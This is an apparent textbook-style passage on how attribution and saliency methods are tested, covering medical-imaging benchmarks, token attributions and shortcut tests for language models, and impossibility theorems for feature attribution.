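An explanation can pass a test of necessity without showing how the network decides. Suppose a network counts edges, answering "house" whenever the average degree is above 2.04. In a BA2Motif graph with a house, deleting any single edge lowers the average to 2.00 and changes the prediction. Every edge therefore passes the test, correctly, since the network depends on each of them. But an explainer that picked edges at random would also pass, and a user who saw a highlighted edge would not learn that the network was only counting.

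## Chest X-rays and brain scans: attributions against known abnormalities

In graph benchmarks, whoever designed the data sets the accepted answer, but for medical images an expert can provide it. A radiologist can outline a tumour or a patch of pneumonia, and a tester can check whether the heat map highlights the same area. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that heat maps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. This matters because a model that diagnoses pneumonia from something outside the lungs may fail at another hospital.

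### Eight methods against networks trained to find disease

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images, with outlines of any pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The other has 14,863 images, with boxes around any pneumonia. The team trained classifiers to detect each disease and judged eight attribution methods by four criteria:

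- **Localisation:** how well the map matches the outline or box.
- **Sensitivity to weights:** whether the map changes when the network's weights are random.
- **Repeatability:** how similar the maps are for two separately trained networks of the same design.
- **Reproducibility:** how similar they are for two networks of different designs.

For localisation, they compared the maps with two alternatives. The first was a network trained directly on the outlines or boxes, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. The second was the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. A random map scores roughly the share of the image that the abnormality covers, so scores can't be compared between the two columns.

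| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image. It was the only method that clearly beat the average picture, which uses neither the model nor the patient's X-ray. Arun and colleagues recommend a dedicated network to anyone who wants to locate disease. That is sound advice, but comparing the maps with the U-Net's output gives only weak evidence about whether they explain the classifier, because the U-Net was trained on outlines of the disease and its output does not show what a separate classifier used.

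On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad, both alone and combined with Integrated Gradients, matched the boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was trained. Plain Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did about equally well with either network. So for these four methods, the overlap between the maps and the boxes did not depend on what the network had learned.

XRAI was the best method at localisation and the most repeatable, but it failed the weight test on both datasets. It takes the boundaries of its regions from the image alone, which probably keeps its maps similar whatever the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation passed, contrary to the 2018 results. A method passed if randomising the network changed its maps more than switching to another patient did, which is easier to achieve if maps of different chests already look alike.

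On pneumothorax, the maps from two trained classifiers had an average similarity (SSIM) of 0.643 for XRAI and 0.176 for SmoothGrad. The outputs of two U-Nets reached 0.976. The U-Nets should agree because they learned to draw the same outlines, but Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations don't have to match across models.

### Radiologists as the benchmark

Because even experts draw different outlines, Adriel Saporta and colleagues set a more realistic target in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) by measuring how well one group of radiologists matched another. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and medical devices. Three others outlined the same findings on the 668 test X-rays, which came from 500 patients. The study's dataset, Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize*, contains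 both sets of outlines.

According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, the team tested Grad-CAM, two variants of it (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion on three designs of convolutional network. Each combination of method and design used an ensemble of 30 networks. Grad-CAM did best, but its average overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than the second group's. The gap was widest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident.

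Part of the gap may come from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which cannot trace a small nodule exactly. The hit rate is fairer to a coarse map because it depends only on whether the map's highest point falls inside the outline. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates for 520 findings in X-rays from the same source. Grad-CAM scored 57.5% on a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point scored 88.8%, so the coarse grid does not explain the whole gap.

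Results also depended on the finding. On X-rays from another hospital, Grad-CAM's hit rate for enlarged hearts was 96.4% with the DenseNet. But an enlarged heart takes up much of the middle of the chest, so a map that always peaked there would also have a high hit rate.

### Whether the method or the model is at fault

As with the graph benchmarks, a low score may mean either that the method is wrong or that the model used something other than the accepted answer. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes the same problem for any ground truth taken from a dataset.

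Some models for detecting COVID-19 used something other than the disease. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, describes an audit by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek, Su-In Lee and colleagues. Many developers used data in which all the COVID-19 X-rays came from one source and all the others from another, so a model could get the right answer by recognising the source. When the team trained networks on such data and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere, accuracy fell by half. The team audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

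The heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm, in addition to the lungs or instead of them. These maps would score badly against outlines of diseased lung, yet they revealed a real problem. The fall in accuracy also showed, without any attribution method, that the networks relied on something specific to their training data. It did not show which features they relied on, and an attribution method may highlight a marker that the network ignores, as the planted watermarks showed. Janizek also warned that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems may become clear only across many.

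Arun and colleagues also mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to drain a pneumothorax. A visible tube is strong evidence that the patient has or had one, but much of the tube may lie outside the outline. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) shows an X-ray that was wrongly classified as a pneumothorax. All four sets of heat maps highlighted the chest tube. One set came from a network that scores each patch of the image separately, so its map is part of the calculation rather than a later reconstruction. This is stronger evidence that the tube caused the error than a Grad-CAM map alone would be.

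Overlap can also be low because the model needs only part of the right object, as with the house in the graph benchmarks. Somani and Prasad's *Rethinking Explainer Trust* gives the example of a map that highlights only the wings of an aeroplane.

### Equal accuracy, different overlap

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that overlap with human outlines mainly measures the model. They took a DenseNet-121 trained on chest X-rays and fine-tuned it on the outlines from Saporta and colleagues, adding a term to the usual classification loss:

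$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big\| g(f,x) - M(x) \big\|^2$$

Here $g(f,x)$ is the heat map rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $M(x)$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, and $n$ is the number of images. Minimising the extra term pushes the map inside the outline. They replaced $M$ with $1 - M$ to push it outside. They used Grad-CAM as the attribution method throughout. The table shows results on separate X-rays for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and for enlargement of the heart and the central part of the chest.

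| Network | Atelectasis: AUROC | Atelectasis: hit rate | Enlargement: AUROC | Enlargement: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Map pushed onto the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Map pushed off the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Judged only by its hit rates for enlargement, Grad-CAM could seem excellent or useless, depending on the network. This is good evidence that an overlap score reflects the combination of model and method. Baniecki and colleagues use this result to dispute Saporta and colleagues' conclusion that low overlap makes the methods unreliable.

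But the experiment does not show that the fine-tuned networks used different parts of the X-ray. The extra term rewards a change in the map, and a network might produce that change by altering the gradients that Grad-CAM uses while still relying on the same evidence. The maps would then be misleading, and the method would be at fault after all. Covering the outlined area and comparing how much each network's output fell would help distinguish the two explanations.

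Baniecki and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with three network designs and four other attribution methods. They measured what share of the top-scoring pixels fell inside the outline, counting as many pixels as the outline contained. The fine-tuning changed this share much more for some combinations of network and method than for others. For SmoothGrad on a Swin transformer, the share differed by 0.243 between the networks pushed in opposite directions, although their AUROCs were 0.724 and 0.723. On a DenseNet-201, the difference did not exceed 0.06 for any method.

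The argument is also weaker when testers compare several methods on the same network, as both Arun and Saporta did, because the model cannot then account for the differences between the methods. The method with the highest overlap still may not be the most faithful. For example, if the network relies on a chest tube, a faithful method would highlight the tube rather than the abnormality.

### Brain scans with artificial lesions

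Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, avoid expert outlines. Experts may overlook a real pattern that a model has found, so a correct map would count as a false alarm. Experts may also mark the wrong area, so a correct map would seem to miss something. Medical opinion also changes, and the paper notes that researchers now dispute the role of certain protein plaques in dementia.

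Their benchmark adds three to five bright artificial lesions to MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults. The network has to say whether the lesions are round or irregular. The team defined the shapes by comparing a lesion's area $A$ with that of a circle with the same perimeter $p$:

$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. A rectangle six times as long as it is wide would score just under 0.4.

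Oliveira and colleagues tested how pre-training affects explanations. Medical datasets are often small, so developers usually start from a network trained on another task. The team used one VGG-16 pre-trained on ImageNet photographs and another pre-trained to tell women's brain scans from men's. They fine-tuned each network to five different depths, keeping the remaining layers fixed. They scored each attribution map by the share of its top $n$ pixels that fell on lesions, where $n$ is the number of lesion pixels in the image.

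The networks pre-trained on photographs were more accurate, but when most of their layers stayed fixed, their explanations were worse under every method. Among networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain scans consistently had better explanations. Accuracy and explanation quality were strongly correlated overall, but individual maps ranged from very good to very poor even for correctly classified images.

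Oliveira and colleagues suggest that features learned from cats and dogs remain in the network and contaminate the maps. For example, Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, covered the brain with a regular grid when the network had first been trained on photographs. Another possibility is that those networks used more of the background as a suppressor variable, which the benchmark counts as an error.

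The networks may also have needed only one lesion per image, since all the lesions in an image are of the same type. If an image had four lesions of equal size, an accurate map confined to one lesion could score as little as 25%, and the maps did generally miss some lesions.

### Recent clinical evaluations

Heat maps from newer networks still match expert outlines poorly. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) tested maps on 165 scans in which the tumour covered 1.6% of the image on average. The best result for Grad-CAM and related methods was 6.2 times the chance level, which means only about a tenth of the attribution fell inside the tumour. The highest hit rate was 25.5%, and some combinations of network and method did no better than chance.

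Grad-CAM placed 33% to 42% of its attribution near the image border for three of the transformers, compared with less than 4% for the convolutional networks. Either these transformers used information from the border or Grad-CAM works poorly on them. Occlusion, which measures the output directly, also placed little attribution on the tumours, with a hit rate of 7.5% for a combination of the networks. Grad-CAM alone therefore does not explain the poor overlap, although covering part of a scan introduces its own distortions.

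On a three-dimensional scan, an attribution map also has to highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which model had produced them. The maps highlighted the slice containing the lesion in 37 cases and the core of the lesion in none.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reported much better results. Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 91% on 912 images, and its average overlap with radiologists' outlines was 0.72 out of 1. Three radiologists improved from 96.7% accuracy without the maps to 99.9% with them, and read the scans about 25% faster. However, they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same scans twice. Even a gain caused by the maps would not prove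 that they were faithful.

Some developers treat a few plausible maps as proof that a model is sound. *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI Using Two-Phase EfficientNetB3 Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents maps for one correctly classified scan from each of four classes and concludes that they "confirm" that the model has learned meaningful anatomy and not spurious artifacts. It takes concentrated attribution as a sign that the model found the tumour, and diffuse attribution on a healthy scan as a sign that the model recognised there was none. But the 165-scan benchmark found that diffuse maps are also common on scans with tumours, and four correct predictions cannot show what the model does when it is wrong.

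## Attributions for language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token attribution gives each token a score. Unlike removing one pixel from a photograph, removing one word from a sentence can reverse its meaning. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" turns criticism into praise, so the change in the model's output reflects both the missing word and the new meaning of the remaining words.

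Testers often replace tokens instead of deleting them. The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which tests models with up to 32 billion weights, sets the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens to zero and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. No token in ordinary text has an embedding of all zeros, so the altered input may be as unlike the model's training data as a photograph full of blank patches is unlike an image model's.

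Each token is represented by an embedding, so its gradient is a list of numbers that the attribution method has to condense into one score. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3) for one token and (0.1, 0.1) for another. The L2 norm, which is the gradient's length as a vector, is 4.2 for the first token and 0.14 for the second. The average is 0 for the first, because its entries cancel, and 0.1 for the second, which reverses the ranking. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results, so positive and negative values can also cancel.

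A classifier outputs one probability, but a chatbot may write a page. One solution is to attribute the log-probability of the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

A language model predicts each token $y_j$ from the prompt and the earlier part of the response, $y_{<j}$. The earlier part makes the next token easier to predict, which can hide the influence of the prompt.

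Some commercial models return only text, with no probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests attributions for such models by changing the prompt and comparing the new response with the original. Removing the highlighted sentences had a limited effect, because a model can write plausible text from memory. Methods that match words also scored better on one similarity measure because the prompt and response shared words. Like the edge detector in the image tests, word matching can score well without revealing anything about the model.

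### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The shortcuts used invented tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** one token marks each class.
- **Token in context:** the class token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
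- **Ordered pair:** when two particular tokens appear together, their order determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, the team also put only one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that neither token alone determined the label. They then trained BERT, a 2018 language model that processes all the words of a text together, and an LSTM, an older design that processes them in order.

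The trained networks were at least 99.7% accurate on texts whose labels followed the shortcut. Networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. The attribution results were very similar when the shortcut contradicted the text's original label, which is stronger evidence that the networks relied on the planted tokens.

The table shows the share of planted tokens in IMDB reviews that each method ranked first, for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two, for the others. The reviews average about 200 tokens, so random choices would score about 0.01 or less.

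| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
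| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the simple gradient was the best method, but only when its entries were condensed with the L2 norm. Averaging them instead reduced its score on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4. Another team, working at the same time, used averages and found only 12% to 13% of the single-token shortcuts in SST2. Bastings and colleagues attribute that failure to the averaging, though a developer could easily have blamed the gradient itself.

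With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients matched gradient times input exactly in every BERT test, probably because BERT rescales its embeddings before using them. Shrinking every embedding by the same factor would leave the output unchanged, and the gradients would keep the same proportions along the path from the baseline to the input. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline raised the single-token score from 0.59 to 0.99, but it raised the score for ordered pairs only from 0.50 to 0.61.

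Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. That advice may not hold for other networks, as the LSTM results show. Each result comes from a single training run. In the later *XAI-Units* test on a small Llama model, Shapley sampling found the trigger word far better than Integrated Gradients. The best method for one language model is therefore a poor guide to the best method for another.

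Which method does best also depends on the test. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews. DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, SHAP on agreement with human annotations, and Integrated Gradients on simplicity.

### Preferences for positions and words

An attribution method may favour certain tokens regardless of what the model does. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for such preferences in texts with nothing to learn. One dataset contained random sequences of 20 full stops and commas, with random labels. Another used the words "table" and "the" along with full stops, and a third used punctuation marks that each appeared once per sequence. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times on each dataset. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

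The team recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in each of 1,000 test sequences. A method with no preference for any position should rank every position first equally often. The team measured the difference from that pattern with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for no difference and would be about 0.92 for a method that always chose the same position.

On the full stops and commas, the gradient's position score was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. In five of the six combinations of dataset and network, the gradient also differed most from the other methods in the positions it selected. On the sequences of different punctuation marks, the gradient's position score for ModernBERT fell to 0.05, but its score for favouring particular marks was 0.56.

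Some of this preference may come from the networks. Even when a network is trained on random labels, its output may respond most to the first token. But the methods disagreed about the same networks, so the networks cannot account for all of it. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others always had the strongest position preference. That is partly arithmetic, because if most methods choose positions fairly evenly, the one furthest from them will also be furthest from an even choice.

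Two standard deletion measures did not detect the gradient's bias. They measure how the prediction changes after removing the top-ranked token and after keeping only that token. Both were near zero for every method, which is accurate for these networks because no token affected the predictions much. The measures therefore cannot distinguish between methods when a model has learned little.

Kamp and colleagues then trained the networks on real text. Each example joined three sentences, of which either all stated a cause or none did, and the dataset contained every order of the three. Both networks scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For BERT, the top token was in the last sentence somewhat too often. Integrated Gradients had the strongest preference on texts that stated causes, although its position preference for BERT had been the lowest or tied for lowest on all the artificial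 datasets. A method's preferences therefore depend on the task, so a developer cannot measure them once and correct for them everywhere.

### Gendered sentences and pre-training

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of general text and then fine-tune it for a task. Associations learned from the general text may affect explanations of how the model does the task. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GECOBench* with sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books. They wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each sentence, and BERT had to identify which version it was given.

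| Version | Only the subject's gender changes | All gendered words change |
|---|---|---|
| Female | She touches the heart of her Aunt. | She touches the heart of her Aunt. |
| Male | He touches the heart of his Aunt. | He touches the heart of his Uncle. |
| Non-binary | They touch the heart of their Aunt. | They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling. |

Each of the two datasets has 1,610 original sentences in three versions, or 4,830 sentences in total, with 966 used for testing. The versions differ only in their gendered words, so a word such as "heart" appears equally often with every label. The correct answer is therefore the set of gendered words, and the benchmark measures what share of the attribution falls on them.

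A network pre-trained on text about old novels may learn to associate certain occupations with men. If an attribution for the new task highlights an occupation, that association may have survived fine-tuning. Wilming and colleagues trained different sets of BERT's layers while keeping accuracy comparable. Attributions improved as they trained more layers, particularly when they fine-tuned or retrained the embeddings. Results on the brain-scan benchmark were similar, and explanations were worse when most layers kept what they had learned from photographs.

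This is good evidence that pre-training affects explanations, but it does not show that the attribution methods are at fault. If BERT still responds to the occupation, a method that highlights it is right about the model. The benchmark uses data truth, so it counts the highlight as an error whether or not BERT uses the occupation. Another problem is that, in the subject-only dataset, the network may need ungendered words such as "of" to identify that the aunt is not the subject and ignore "Aunt". Like suppressor variables, these words can help the model without being related to the label.

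### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. A scan contains thousands of small volumes, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many. Testing 10,000 volumes at a threshold that noise passes one time in 1,000 will produce about ten false positives.

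*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) argues that research on explaining AI has the same problem and a deeper one. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights, averaged its internal activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Many of the correlations were nominally significant. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance, even though the network had never been trained.

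A correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about which words were in the sentence. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with randomised versions of it. The tester chooses a measure $T$ of how good an explanation is, such as the probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ random ones:

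$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $\hat p = 8/101 \approx 0.08$, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. As few as 20 random networks can be enough to reach significance, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

In the sentiment experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none significantly beat probes on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random versions. These results show that a probe's accuracy gives little evidence that training put the information in BERT, though BERT may still contain it.

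The original randomisation tests compare the maps from a trained and a random network, while the new test compares how well the attribution method works on each. The paper suggests that $T$ be the correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of real interventions. For a linear model, gradient times input perfectly predicts the effect of setting each feature to zero, whether the weights are trained or random. Every random model would therefore tie with the trained one, giving $\hat p = 1$ for a method that is exactly right. The test can show that a finding is specific to the trained network, but a faithful method can fail it.

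More fundamentally, the paper distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability. Estimation error comes from limited data or random choices, such as KernelSHAP using too few samples, and more samples reduce it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, so more evidence of the same kind does not help to choose between them.

Its example is a network in which two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is A OR B. Keeping only A and setting B to zero gives the right output for every input, and so does keeping only B and setting A to zero. Preferring the smaller explanation does not help, because the two are the same size. But if the tester forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, while the explanation "only B matters" predicts 0. Interventions like this rule out both short explanations and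 leave the one that includes both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

The paper lists two other ways to fail. The best explanation of the permitted kind may still fit badly, as a linear explanation does when features interact strongly. The researcher may also measure one thing and claim another, for example by taking a probe's accuracy as proof that the model uses the information.

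### Attributing outputs to internal components

Some recent methods score parts of the network instead of words. Many use sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned list, in the hope that people can interpret each one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that random versions of these autoencoders matched trained ones on two kinds of test, one of which edited the features to change the model's behaviour. Good scores on those tests are therefore little evidence that the model uses the learned features.

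*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for such features with the effects of changing the features. With a linear model, the rank correlation was 0.24 for importance, which remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and 0.03 for the direction of the effect. With a small neural network instead, none of seven tests of SHAP and other methods remained significant. Part of the mismatch between scores and effects may come from the experiment's design, because the scores covered only the last token while the interventions changed every token.

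Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Their method learns a ranking of a network's components by keeping a different number of them at each training step. To test a ranking, they run the model on one prompt, leave the top-ranked components unchanged, and replace the activations of the rest with those from a second prompt that has a different correct answer. The score is 1 if the model's preference for the original answer is as strong as in the intact model, and 0 if it is the same as when every component is replaced. The final result is the area under the curve of this score as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%.

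The method got 5.6 on a public leaderboard, and the runner-up got 1.95. These learned rankings do far better than a random ranking, which gets about 0.25. A random ranking scores above zero because the score has to reach 1 when the test keeps every component. If it rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the last half of the range, the area is $\frac12 \times \frac12 \times 1 = 0.25$.

But a reduced model that behaved exactly like the full one at every size would score only about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components push the output towards the answer much more strongly than the whole model does, probably because the selection leaves out components that push against it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit, and they also measure whether small selections still give the right answer. Integrated Gradients came much closer on that measure and sometimes did slightly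 better.

### Predicting a model's next answer

Explanations can also be tested by whether they help someone predict what the model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this with 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. A language model answered both. A second model, the predictor, received the first question and answer, with or without an explanation of that answer, and had to predict the first model's answer to the other question.

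The attribution method altered parts of the passage to find which sentences and words affected the answer. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions about Llama-3-8B, in percentage points.

| Explanation shown | Predictor: GPT-5-mini | Predictor: DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Random sentence | +4.5 | – |
| Top sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +3.9 |
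| Top word | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Top evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Explanation the model wrote after answering | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +17.9 |

With GPT-5-mini, the top sentence improved 265 predictions and worsened 61. The comparison with random sentences is the best evidence here for attribution, because it shows that the choice of sentence mattered. Single words hardly helped, whether or not the method chose them.

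However, the gain may come from facts in the quoted sentences rather than from insight into the model. The published instructions give the predictor the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence supplies facts that the predictor lacks. For example, one top sentence mentions both an invention in 1804 and a patent in 1805. The rewritten version keeps only the patent, so it would not help with a question about the invention. Losing such facts may be why rewriting removed most of the gain. Adding one word to the top sentence halved the gain with GPT-5-mini, so wording also mattered.

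A similar problem affects the step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of the improvement came from information about the task. Hong and Roth did not report the same check for top sentences. In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller model to imitate the answers and explanations, and attributions did not consistently keep their advantage.

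### Building attribution into the model

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs argue that post-hoc attribution methods fail because the model wasn't trained to support them. An ordinary language model isn't trained to handle a zero embedding, so its output for one may not be meaningful, and its gradient may not predict the effect of removing a whole word. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore text in which random tokens have been masked. Because it has processed masked text in training, occlusion with the mask as the baseline is a more meaningful measure of a token's influence.

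The model also passes its internal signal through a layer of labelled concepts from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each output token exactly equals the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder that no concept explains. Madsen and colleagues report that its benchmark results are within about 10% of the average for comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

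This design removes the main objection to deletion tests on text, but masking one token at a time still misses redundant evidence. If either of two words is enough to produce the output, both score zero, as in the OR example. The concept scores add up exactly, but a concept's label can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A user would draw the wrong conclusion from its contribution even though the number was correct.

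BERT learned to fill in masked words during pre-training, but in the shortcut tests LIME often worked better when it replaced words with BERT's token for unknown words than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this was because the mask token did not appear during fine-tuning.

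## Theorems on what attributions cannot tell a user

Even if an explainer computed its scores exactly as defined and passed a faultless benchmark, a user would still have to work out what the scores imply about the model. A loan applicant whose income scores zero may conclude that earning more would not help. A developer who sees a low score for a watermark may conclude that the network ignores it. Several groups have studied mathematically when such conclusions follow, and for common methods they often don't.

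### Same score, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X')$$

The baseline $X'$ can be a single input, as is usual for Integrated Gradients, or a set of data, as for SHAP. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the score that feature would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

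For a model with one feature, completeness alone determines the score. Take the input $t = 2$, the baseline $t = 0$ and three functions that a tiny ReLU network can compute:

$$f_{\text{up}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1), \qquad f_{\text{flat}} = t - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1), \qquad f_{\text{down}} = 2t - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$$

All three functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature scores 1 in each case. But if $t$ rises from 2 to 2.2, the outputs become 1.2, 1 and 0.8. Functions that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. Adding $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-t)$ to $f_{\text{up}}$ changes nothing above $t = 1$, yet the score falls from 1 to −4 because the output at the baseline is now 5. All these scores are correct as comparisons with the baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what a small change would do. The gradient at $t = 2$ does distinguish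 the three functions, since it is 1, 0 and −1 respectively.

The main theorem generalises this example. Fix an input, a feature, an interval around that feature's value and two possible behaviours within the interval, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to decide which behaviour the model has. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right over all the falling models, and its specificity is the same for the rising ones. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

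$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin. For example, a rule that correctly classifies every falling model must misclassify at least one rising model.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and gets that number as its score. The model can ignore the other features, so linearity reduces the problem to one feature. Completeness then makes the score depend on outputs far from the input, which can take any values without affecting the behaviour nearby. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same score, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart. This is a case of the non-identifiability described in the dead-salmon paper.

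The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the interval. It also requires the class of possible models to contain every function that follows the chosen behaviour inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but linear models cannot.

Researchers do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. On-off features like these fall outside the theorem as stated, but the inference can still fail. For example, a model might output 1 if exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), each feature adds 1 to the output if it is switched on first and subtracts 1 if it is switched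 on second. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, even though switching off either feature changes the output from 0 to 1.

### Average cases and trained networks

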